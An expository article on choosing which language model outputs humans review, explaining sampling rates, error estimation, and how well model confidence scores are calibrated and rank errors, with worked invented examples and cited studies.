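# Adaptive Human Review of Language Model Outputs: Setting Review Rates from Past Errors and Model Confidence

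## What human review of model outputs is for, and what a review rate is

In human review of model outputs, people check what a language model has produced, such as a summary, a total copied from an invoice, or an answer to a patient's question. Organisations often generate far more text with these models than their staff can read. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how people check some of the answers before users see them, while wrong answers that go unchecked still reach users. Adaptive human review is a family of methods for choosing which outputs to review and revising that choice over time. The methods use the errors that reviewers found earlier and confidence scores, which are numbers meant to be higher when an output is more likely to be correct.

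### The setting and its terms

Outputs arrive in a stream, say week by week, and reviewers have time to check a fixed number of them. Each output is right or wrong by a standard set in advance, such as whether a total matches the invoice, and a wrong one is an output error. Only outputs that someone has reviewed have a "right" or "wrong" label.

Medical researchers have dealt with this gap for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on verification bias. This bias can distort estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when only some patients, not chosen at random, get a definitive diagnosis. Machine learning researchers call the same problem selective labels.

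*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on the overall error rate based on reviewers' labels alone, and these bounds are very wide. Suppose reviewers check 500 outputs out of 10,000 and find 25 wrong. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.25%, if every unchecked output is right, to 95.25%, if every unchecked output is wrong. To justify a narrower range, we need to know how the team picked the 500.

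The review rate is the share of a group of outputs that people check. The review probability, written π, is the chance, fixed before the draw, that a particular output goes to a reviewer. If a team always checks the first 500 of each week's 10,000 outputs, its weekly review rate is 5%, but π is 1 for those 500 outputs and 0 for the rest. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) advises managers to log the review probability with each record, and adds that a global average rate is not enough if reviewers effectively skip some segments.

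A stratum is a group of outputs sampled the same way, such as those of one document type. A stratum defined by confidence scores is called a confidence band. Under uniform sampling, every output has the same review probability π.

### Three aims

The most obvious purpose of review is to catch errors before they do harm. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, state this aim formally. Let p be the error rate over all outputs, b the review rate and R the share of all errors that reviewers catch. The error rate among the unreviewed outputs is then p(1 − R)/(1 − b). With p and b fixed, this rate depends only on R, so choosing better which outputs to review lowers it by raising R. The formula assumes that a caught error does no harm. In Park and colleagues' benchmark of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, the available evidence allowed a mechanical correction for only about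 160 of the 360 wrong answers. A reviewer could withhold the others, but could not simply fix them from the source.

Measuring the error rate is a different job. A manager may need the figure to decide whether to keep a model in use, or to report to a client, and an individual error then matters only as evidence about the rest. Pinterest runs a daily measurement of this kind, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. It estimates the share of user views that went to content breaking a given policy. The platform's safety models supply risk scores, which influence what enters the sample but never count as labels, so the estimates stay comparable when the company changes its enforcement thresholds. (The labels come from a language model that staff validate against human judgments,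 a shortcut with errors of its own.)

Review can also show that the error rate has changed, since error rates drift over time, as do inputs and models. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that compares a model's average error since deployment with its level under normal conditions and raises an alarm when the excess passes a set tolerance. They limit the probability of a false alarm and then try to reduce the delay before a true one. Some other monitoring methods use no labels and compare only the distributions of the data. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, these can flag shifts that don't affect performance, whereas methods that track the error rate detect a fall in performance directly but need labels.

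### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A company uses a language model to extract data from business documents. The model produces 10,000 outputs a week, and the staff can review 500. Confidence scores divide the outputs into three bands.

| Confidence band | Outputs | Share wrong | Wrong outputs | Reviews under uniform sampling | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
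| High | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 400 | 8 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 75 | 7.5 |
| Low | 500 | 40% | 200 | 25 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.1% | 510 | 500 | 25.5 |

The company knows the size of each band but not the number of errors in it. An output in the high band is the least likely to contain an error, but the band is so large that it holds nearly a third of all the errors.

Reviewing the riskiest outputs can find errors at a high rate and still miss most of them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks machine translations from Pali by estimated risk. Among the 500 riskiest, 28.0% had major errors, compared with an estimated 2.9% in the whole corpus. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of the corpus would catch only an estimated 40.0% of the major errors. A panel of language models judged which translations had major errors, so the panel's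 mistakes affect these percentages.

### Uniform sampling as a baseline

The simplest rule gives each of the 10,000 outputs a review probability of 0.05. Reviewers then find about 5% of the errors in every band, or about 25 in all, which is few for 500 reviews. About 485 wrong outputs get through, so even if staff correct everything they find, the residual error (the wrong outputs that remain after review, as a share of all outputs) is about 4.8%.

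For measurement the rule does better. The team's estimate of the error rate is the share of wrong outputs in its sample. A different random 500 from the same week would give a somewhat different answer, perhaps 22 errors (4.4%) or 30 (6.0%). The standard error expresses the typical size of this variation; formally, it is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the samples the team might have drawn. For a share p and n reviews it is

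√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.051 × 0.949/500) ≈ 0.0098,

or 0.98 percentage points. In practice the team does not know p and puts its own estimate in the formula.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true rate. A sample with 5.1% of outputs wrong gives an interval from about 3.2% to 7.0%. Dobi and colleagues report their daily estimates with intervals of the same form.

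The formula treats the 500 reviews as a sample from an unlimited number of outputs. Choi and colleagues correct for a finite batch by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 minus the review rate. Here the correction lowers the figure from 0.98 to 0.96, so the uncorrected figure is slightly cautious.

The standard error formula is unreliable when a sample contains very few errors. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of language models that read clinical trial protocols, experts checked 24 randomly selected data elements from outside the low-confidence group and confirmed all of them. The formula would give a standard error of zero, even though a true error rate of 10% would produce no errors in a sample of 24 about one time in twelve.

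Precision depends far more on the number of reviews than on the review rate. If the company produced 100,000 outputs a week with the same share wrong, 500 random reviews would still give a standard error of about 0.98 points, although the review rate would have fallen to 0.5% and reviewers would catch only one error in 200. A review rate high enough to measure the share of wrong outputs may therefore catch very few of them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews.

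Uniform sampling is also slow to reveal a change. Suppose the share of wrong outputs in the high band doubles from 2% to 4%, adding 160 errors a week and raising the overall error rate from 5.1% to 6.7%. The standard error of the difference between two weekly estimates is about 1.5 points, so a rise of 1.6 points is hard to distinguish from chance. A running average since deployment, as in Zhang and colleagues' monitor, is less noisy but changes slowly. After ten weeks at 5.1% and one at 6.7%, the true average would be only about 5.2%.

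### Why one rule can fail another aim

Suppose the company puts all 500 reviews into the low band instead. Reviewers find 200 errors, about eight times as many as before. The error rate among the unreviewed outputs drops to 3.3%, and residual error to 3.1%.

In the reviewed sample, 40% of outputs are wrong, but the overall error rate of 5.1% can't be calculated from that sample because π was zero for the other 9,500 outputs. A manager who assumed those outputs were all correct would report an error rate of 2%. If the share of wrong outputs in the high band doubled, the reviewed sample would not change.

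A sample that favours risky outputs less strongly also distorts the raw count. The Pali study deliberately oversampled translations that were likely to contain errors, and 6.9% of the 3,000 in its sample had major errors, more than twice the estimated rate for the corpus. Weighting can correct for this as long as every output had some chance of being selected.

Tax authorities have long faced this conflict. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate audit programmes at the US Internal Revenue Service. One audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The other picks returns that look likely to yield money, and the agency does not use its results to estimate individual underreporting. In the paper's simulations, a single programme that chose returns by predicted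 yield alone produced substantially biased population estimates, and even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. Critics of random audits, however, object to the burden on taxpayers who did nothing wrong. At the document company, the burden is on reviewers' time, because under uniform sampling about 392 of the 500 weekly reviews confirm high-confidence outputs that were already correct.

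A chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease shows the conflict between finding the most serious errors in model outputs and estimating how common errors are. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, had a second AI model screen all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days. People reviewed the 224 conversations flagged by the screening or by users' negative feedback, and specialists confirmed five critical events, three of which involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. Neurologists separately examined a random 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the screening had rated good, and found critical errors in four, including an inappropriate drug recommendation. The 95% interval for that 4% rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, or roughly 30 to 180 of the 1,803 conversations. Reviewing only the flagged conversations could not have produced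 this estimate, but the random sample contained none of the failures involving suicidal users, which were rare and which a patient-safety team would least want to miss. I take this as a good argument for reviewing both flagged conversations and a random sample, although a sample of 100 leaves the number of conversations with missed critical errors very uncertain.

### Fixed thresholds and active learning

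Many review systems use a fixed threshold, so people check everything that scores below, say, 0.7, and the workload varies with the scores. If the company set its threshold to cover only the low band, reviewers would have exactly 500 outputs to check. If it included the medium band too, they would find 350 errors but would need to check 2,000 outputs, four times their capacity. If an update made the model more confident but no more accurate, reviewers would check fewer outputs even though the errors remained. Gulati and Wunder keep the workload fixed by sending the lowest-scoring outputs to review until capacity runs out. Apart from ties at the cutoff, though, π is still 1 below it and 0 above it, so reviewers don't see errors among confident outputs.

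Adaptive review keeps the number of reviews fixed and reallocates them as results come in. If reviewers find errors in 12% of outputs for one document type, up from 3%, that type gets more of next week's 500 reviews. Other types get fewer, but their review probability must stay above zero if the method is also meant to measure errors or detect drift.

Active learning also uses a model's uncertainty to decide which items people should label, but its purpose is to train a better model. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply the idea to estimation and point out that the change of goal calls for different sampling rules. Suppose an unusual invoice layout causes a hundred nearly identical mistakes. A handful of labelled examples may be enough to teach the model the layout, and labelling the rest would add little. But all hundred mistakes still need correcting for the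 customers who receive those invoices, and all of them count towards the error rate.

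## Confidence scores, calibration and discrimination

The document company sorts its outputs into bands by confidence score, so every output needs a score before anyone reviews it. Engineers can obtain scores in several ways, but the methods available to a team depend largely on whether the model's vendor exposes token probabilities.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the output gives the sequence probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes this as the natural extension of a classifier's confidence to generated text. Long outputs get low values whatever their quality. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product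 is 0.66 for four tokens and 0.12 for twenty. Analysts therefore often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

When a model must answer with one of a few labels, it still assigns some probability to other words. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, correct for this by dividing the chosen label's probability by the total for all allowed labels. Suppose a model has to label a document as an invoice, a receipt or a contract, and assigns the three words probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. The normalised score for "invoice" is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

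Free text, such as a summary, can be correct in many wordings, each with its own probability, so a low sequence probability may only mean that other good wordings exist. One remedy is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability that the model then gives to "true". Xie and colleagues ask for "Yes" or "No" and normalise over those two words, so probabilities of 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "No" give a score of 0.80. Asking the question adds only one generated token per output, but the vendor still has to expose token probabilities.

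Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models don't expose token probabilities. Verbalised confidence needs only text, because the prompt asks the model to state its confidence as a number or in a phrase such as "almost certain". This stated confidence doesn't simply restate the token probabilities, at least in Gemma 3 27B, the open model that Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied.

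Self-consistency also needs only the model's text output. The team runs the same input K times, with some randomness, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If four runs out of five read an invoice total as 1,240, the score is 0.8. This takes K times as much computation as a single run. With K = 5, the score can take only a handful of values, so many outputs will tie at 1.0. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) also averages the score with verbalised confidence. If the four agreeing runs state a mean confidence of 0.90, the combined score is 0.85. For longer texts, someone must first decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

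An LLM judge, a language model that marks outputs as right or wrong, can supply a confidence score for an output without access to the model that wrote it. The score may be a grade the judge returns or a probability the team derives from the judge's verdict by any of the methods above. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) deals with the confidence of models that grade students' answers. An output's score should be the probability that the output is right, which can differ from the judge's confidence in its verdict. If a judge is 95% confident that an output is wrong, the output's score should be 0.05.

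### Calibration

Ten invented outputs, seven of them right, are enough to work through the usual measures.

| Output | Score | Result | Squared difference | Share wrong among this output and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right | 0.0001 | 0% |
| B | 0.97 | right | 0.0009 | 0% |
| C | 0.95 | wrong | 0.9025 | 33% |
| D | 0.93 | right | 0.0049 | 25% |
| E | 0.91 | right | 0.0081 | 20% |
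| F | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 | 17% |
| G | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 | 14% |
| H | 0.70 | wrong | 0.4900 | 25% |
| I | 0.50 | right | 0.2500 | 22% |
| J | 0.40 | wrong | 0.1600 | 30% |

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(output is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite sample can test this at every value of p, so analysts group outputs with similar scores into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean score, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

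ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n outputs. Put A to E in one bin, F to H in another, and I and J in the last. The mean scores are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45, and the accuracies 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. ECE is then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11.

That figure depends heavily on the bins. A single bin for all ten outputs gives 0.09, because the slight underconfidence of I and J offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Ten bins of one output each give 0.32. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning rule, and comparisons between models require the same rule and similar numbers of outputs.

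The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the result, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. A lower Brier score is better. The squared differences in the table add up to 1.919, so the Brier score is 0.192, and nearly half of it comes from output C, a confident error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

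### Discrimination

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, if one correct and one incorrect output are drawn at random, the correct one will have the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one.

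The ten outputs form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong output. Two correct outputs, A and B, score above the wrong output C, six score above H, and all seven score above J. AUROC is therefore (2 + 6 + 7)/21 = 0.71.

The risk-coverage curve plots the share of unreviewed outputs that are wrong (risk) against the share of all outputs that go unreviewed (coverage), when people review the lowest-scoring outputs first. The last column of the table gives the points on the curve. If people review the three lowest-scoring outputs, they catch the errors in H and J, coverage is 70% and risk is 1/7, or 14%. Reviewing two more, F and G, would raise the risk to 20%, because both are right and C, which is wrong, would still go unreviewed.

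*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Averaging the last column gives an area of about 0.19 for these outputs. A random order would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect order 0.06. Someone planning a workload may prefer a single point on the curve. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* uses the largest share of outputs that can go through while accuracy stays above a target. With a target of 85%, that share is 70% here.

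### Two scores that pull the properties apart

Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right. A constant score is 0.90 for every output. A compressed score is 0.99 for each correct output and 0.97 for each wrong one.

| | Constant score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, with one bin per score value | 0 | 0.106 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors found by reviewing the 100 lowest scores | 10 on average | 100 |

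A constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated and can reach an ECE near zero, but it is useless for choosing what to review. Every output ties, so the team might as well choose at random. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) gives the example of a city where it rains every other day. Forecasting a 50% chance of rain each day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

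With the compressed score, outputs at 0.97 are never right, so the numbers are badly misleading. But the score ranks every error below every correct output, so reviewing the 100 lowest-scoring outputs catches every error. A team that sends everything below 0.7 to review would catch none of them. A team whose database rounds scores to one decimal place would also catch none, since all 1,000 scores would become 1.0.

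The Brier score slightly favours the constant score, which makes it a poor guide for choosing between scores for a review queue. It mixes calibration with discrimination, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows how to separate them. To adapt one of the paper's examples to documents, suppose half the pages are printed and half are handwritten, and the model reads 90% of the printed pages correctly but only 10% of the handwritten ones. If every page gets a score of 0.5, the score is calibrated, so miscalibration adds nothing to its Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from giving both types the same score, and 0.09 would remain even if printed pages were scored 0.9 and handwritten pages 0.1.

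### What each use of a score requires

Ranking outputs for review uses only the order of their scores, so it needs discrimination. The numerical values matter when a manager wants to estimate the remaining errors from the scores without further labels. The expected number of errors among unreviewed outputs is the sum of (1 − score) over those outputs. For outputs A to G, the sum is 0.70, and there was one actual error. In the company's high band, 8,000 outputs with a mean score of 0.98 imply 160 errors, which is correct. If the mean were 0.995 with the ranking unchanged, reviewers would see the same outputs, but the manager would expect only 40 errors in that band.

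The scores must be calibrated among the outputs that go unreviewed. It is not enough for the mean score to match accuracy over the whole week, a weaker condition that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call global balance. A model can be overconfident in its high scores and underconfident in its low ones, so that the two errors cancel in the mean. Review then removes the low-scoring outputs and leaves the overconfident ones.

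Stratified measurement, in which people review a random sample from each band and weight the results by band size, is valid even if the scores have neither calibration nor discrimination. The estimate comes from the reviewers' labels, and the scores are used only to divide the outputs into bands. If the scores carried no information, the estimate would still be valid but no more precise than one from uniform sampling. Discrimination adds precision because it separates groups with different error rates. If the company reviews exactly 5% of each band, the standard error falls from 0.98 to about 0.91 percentage points, since chance no longer affects how many low-confidence outputs enter the sample. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, a framework for checking substitute measurements at Meta, call calibration essential for estimating prevalence. That holds when the estimate is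 calculated from the scores themselves.

### Recalibrating on reviewed outputs

Recalibration uses reviewers' labels to replace each score with a corrected one. In temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues recommended, engineers divide the model's raw label scores by a single number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that engineers can get the same result from the probabilities alone, by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results over all labels. With two labels at 0.90 and 0.10 and T = 2, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, so 0.90 becomes 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.316) = 0.75. Engineers can apply the same formula to any score between 0 and 1 by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two labels.

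Analysts usually pick the T that makes the reviewers' labels most probable. If a small sample contains no errors, this rule pushes T towards zero and makes the model look even more certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1, so that the correction cannot raise confidence. Temperature scaling also can't repair the compressed score, because outputs at 0.97 should drop to 0, but with two labels any score above 0.5 stays above 0.5.

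Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels. The procedure sorts the reviewed outputs by score, starts with 1 for each correct output and 0 for each wrong one, and averages neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower value. On the ten outputs it assigns 0 to J, 0.5 to H and I, 0.8 to C, D, E, F and G, and 1 to A and B. ECE on these outputs is now zero, but only because the assigned values are the accuracies of these same outputs. Two correct outputs are too few to justify a value of 1 for every score above 0.97, so the team needs far more labels to fit the function and fresh ones to check it.

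Neither the original scores nor the corrected ones put output C, the confident error, below a correct output such as G. A strictly increasing correction preserves the order of every pair, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can also create ties. On these ten outputs, the ties raise AUROC from 0.71 to 0.83, because a wrongly ordered pair counts as half a win once it is tied. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the data used to fit it. But no pair has moved into the right order, and the three lowest-scoring outputs are still H, I and J. Accordingly, Darmon and colleagues list only a different score or a retrained model as remedies for poor discrimination, and no adjustment to the existing scores.

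The reviewed outputs must also resemble unreviewed ones with the same score. If staff choose outputs by score alone, the accuracy they find at each score is a fair estimate, although high scores will have few labels. If they also follow up customer complaints, the reviewed outputs will be worse than unreviewed ones with the same score, and the corrected scores will be too low. Darmon and colleagues give the example of a review queue with too much flagged content, and they reweight such a sample before using it to check or adjust anything.

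A correction can change the ranking if it uses more information than the score. With three or more labels, temperature scaling does this unintentionally. Suppose one output has label probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.42 and 0. At T = 2, their top scores become 0.46 and 0.54, which reverses their order and may improve or worsen the ranking. Recalibrating each document type separately adds information deliberately. If reviewers find that invoices scored 0.90 are right 97% of the time and contracts with the same score only 80% of the time, separate corrections will send the contracts to review first.

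## How well confidence scores predict errors in language model outputs

Choi and colleagues reported measurements of verbalised confidence in October 2026. They asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions, justify each answer in at most 30 words and give the probability that it was right as a whole number from 1 to 100. Ten models answered up to 8,000 exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and eight answered 1,000 questions with images from the MMMU-Pro benchmark.

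### Stated confidence on exam questions

Answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate on both benchmarks, but the confidence scores themselves were unreliable. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, with mean confidence exceeding accuracy by up to 59.6 percentage points. Their accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the best calibration on MMLU-Pro, but on MMMU-Pro its mean confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy and its ECE was 0.108. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and the two are equal when confidence is off in the same direction in every bin. Here they nearly match, so almost all of the model's miscalibration was overconfidence. Choi and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results don't show how well the scores would rank outputs for review.

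*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 open and closed models on reasoning tasks, also found that models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern appears when confidence varies less than accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence is 85% on clean scans, where it is right 95% of the time, and 75% on blurred ones, where it is right 50% of the time. The blurred scans still go to review first, but a manager who relies on the scores to estimate errors will expect 25% of them to be wrong when 50% are.

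Confidence scores appear to predict errors much better on some exams. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test on Brazilian university entrance exams, models rated their own uncertainty, and more than 90% of the answers with the two lowest uncertainty ratings were correct. Accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. *BAS* (2026), which evaluates confidence by the decisions it would support, reports near-zero ECE for large models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but severe overconfidence in harder settings.

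Part of the difference may come from accuracy alone. If two models report 95% confidence in every answer, the one with 93% accuracy has a gap of 2 points between confidence and accuracy, and the one with 60% accuracy has a gap of 35. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that comparisons should control for accuracy, because doing so can change how the models rank.

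### Comparing kinds of score

A team with access to token probabilities can use those instead of asking the model to state its confidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared the two methods on 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions with short free-text answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the log-probabilities of its answer tokens. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20.

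The researchers also showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It marked 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones as correct. A team that reviewed only the answers marked incorrect would check about 9% of the total (2% of the right answers plus 32% of the wrong ones). About 84% of those would be errors, but the team would miss about two thirds of all errors.

The probability behind a yes-or-no verdict gives a finer ranking than the verdict alone. Xie and colleagues used this probability for three free-answer tasks and label probabilities for four classification tasks. Across the seven tasks, average AUROC for five open models ranged from 0.749 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.810 for Qwen3 30B, and average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. Normalising the probabilities over the allowed answers made a large difference for some models, raising Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC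 from 0.538 to 0.748, but left GLM-4 9B's at 0.79. A poor result may therefore come from how an engineer computes the score.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The entropy of its first answer token, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens, did considerably better. So did a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right. A probe can't be used with most commercial models because it needs access to those activations, and training it also requires labelled answers.

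The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA, without supporting documents, for the two sizes of Gemma 3.

| Model | Score | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Stated confidence | 0.74 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Log-probability of the answer | 0.76 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | Stated confidence | 0.554 | Cacioli |
| Gemma 3 4B | Entropy of the first token | 0.701 | Cacioli |
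| Gemma 3 4B | Normalised "Yes" probability | 0.775 | Xie and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | Probe on internal activations | 0.805 | Cacioli |

The studies used different prompts and question samples, so small differences between their results mean little. But stated confidence predicted errors so poorly in the smaller model that the different prompts and samples can't explain it. A team that runs a small model on its own machines should probably base the confidence score on token probabilities, which it can already access.

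Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency over ten samples, but the self-consistency score there is the number of samples that matched the answer key. A review team has no answer key and can only count how many samples agree with one another. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared this agreement among samples with stated confidence and P(True). Ding tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from each of two hard benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level questions with four options) and AIME (a mathematics competition with whole-number answers).

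Ding measured how well each signal predicts correctness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the two orderings match. On GPQA the correlations were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the 95% intervals are very wide (0.05 to 0.57 for agreement), and those for the other two signals include zero, so the data can't establish which signal is best. Ding could extract a usable stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and 3 of the 50 AIME questions. A team that relies on stated confidence therefore needs a rule for outputs without a score, and sending them to review seems safer.

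Translation allows a finer test of confidence scores because an error may affect only a few words. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) examined translations from English into five languages by two older open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had marked the wrong passages in 534 test sentences per language. The researchers used F1 to measure how well each score detected wrong tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that are flagged).

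F1 for detecting wrong tokens ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. An F1 of 0.23 can mean that 23% of the flagged tokens are wrong and 23% of the wrong tokens are flagged. Random flagging averaged 0.04 for one model and 0.06 for the other, so the confidence scores carried some information, but far too little to show a reviewer which word to check. Normalised entropy was well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.05 to 0.06, but it detected errors poorly, with an average F1 of 0.13 for both models. The scores for Llama3-70B also tended to understate how often its tokens were correct, so overconfidence isn't universal.

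The models' internal scores and stated scores predicted errors about equally well in this study, with little or no correlation between the two. This suggests that they miss different errors and that combining them might work better than using either alone. In Ding's small comparison, however, averaging the rankings gave a correlation of 0.30, no better than agreement alone.

### Scores bunched near the top

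Models' stated confidence is rarely low. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on school mathematics and found that most stated values were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Confidence can be even higher in small models. Cacioli found near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's answers, of which only 57.2% were right, and cites his earlier study, which found rates above 90% for instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

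Bunching limits a score even if the few low values are accurate. Suppose 9,800 of the document company's 10,000 weekly outputs score 0.95 and the other 200 score lower. Suppose also that all 200 are wrong. Reviewers catch those first, which leaves 300 reviews and 310 errors among 9,800 tied outputs. Choosing at random, they find nine or ten more. AUROC for this score is

(200 + 310 × 0.5)/510 ≈ 0.70,

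because each of the 200 errors ranks below every correct output and each of the other 310 ties with every correct output.

Probabilities can cluster near 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues used their score to decide when Qwen3 4B should look up documents before answering a TriviaQA question. The score was below 0.1 for 25.0% of questions and below 0.9 for 30.6%. Only about 6% of questions fell in between, so moving a review threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would hardly change the workload. After supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the score was below 0.1 for 1.6% of questions and below 0.7 for 57.6%, so changing the threshold could substantially change the number of lookups.

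Training a model to state more varied confidence has proved harder. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence value based on its success rate over ten samples. In his first attempt, which he preregistered, he used only training questions for which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the target values were therefore high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he added the questions the model usually got wrong, AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

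The retrained model also gave almost only two confidence scores, 5% and 95%, each for about half the answers. Answers scored at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Such scores divide outputs into two useful groups, but they don't help a team that can review only 5% of outputs choose among the low-scoring half. Cacioli describes the second result as exploratory and in need of replication.

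### Errors that repeat

Self-consistency relies on a model's wrong answers varying between runs. Random errors do vary, but a systematic misreading can recur every time. If a supplier prints the total without tax in bold and the model treats bold figures as the amount due, five repeated runs will all return the wrong total, with a confidence score of 1.0.

In the main part of Ding's study, 53 participants in a graduate computing course asked three models in the gpt-4.1 family questions, repeating each question 50 times, for a total of 265,000 samples. On 182 GPQA questions, at least 80% of the answers from the largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed in 77% of the question runs. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement runs (95% interval 40% to 56%).

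The smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate, at 52% against 48%. Its agreement was also the better guide to correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.35 against 0.20. These correlations can be put on the more familiar scale. If a share p of the answers is right and no scores tie,

rank correlation = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5),

which gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. Ties are common in this data, so the true values are somewhat lower.

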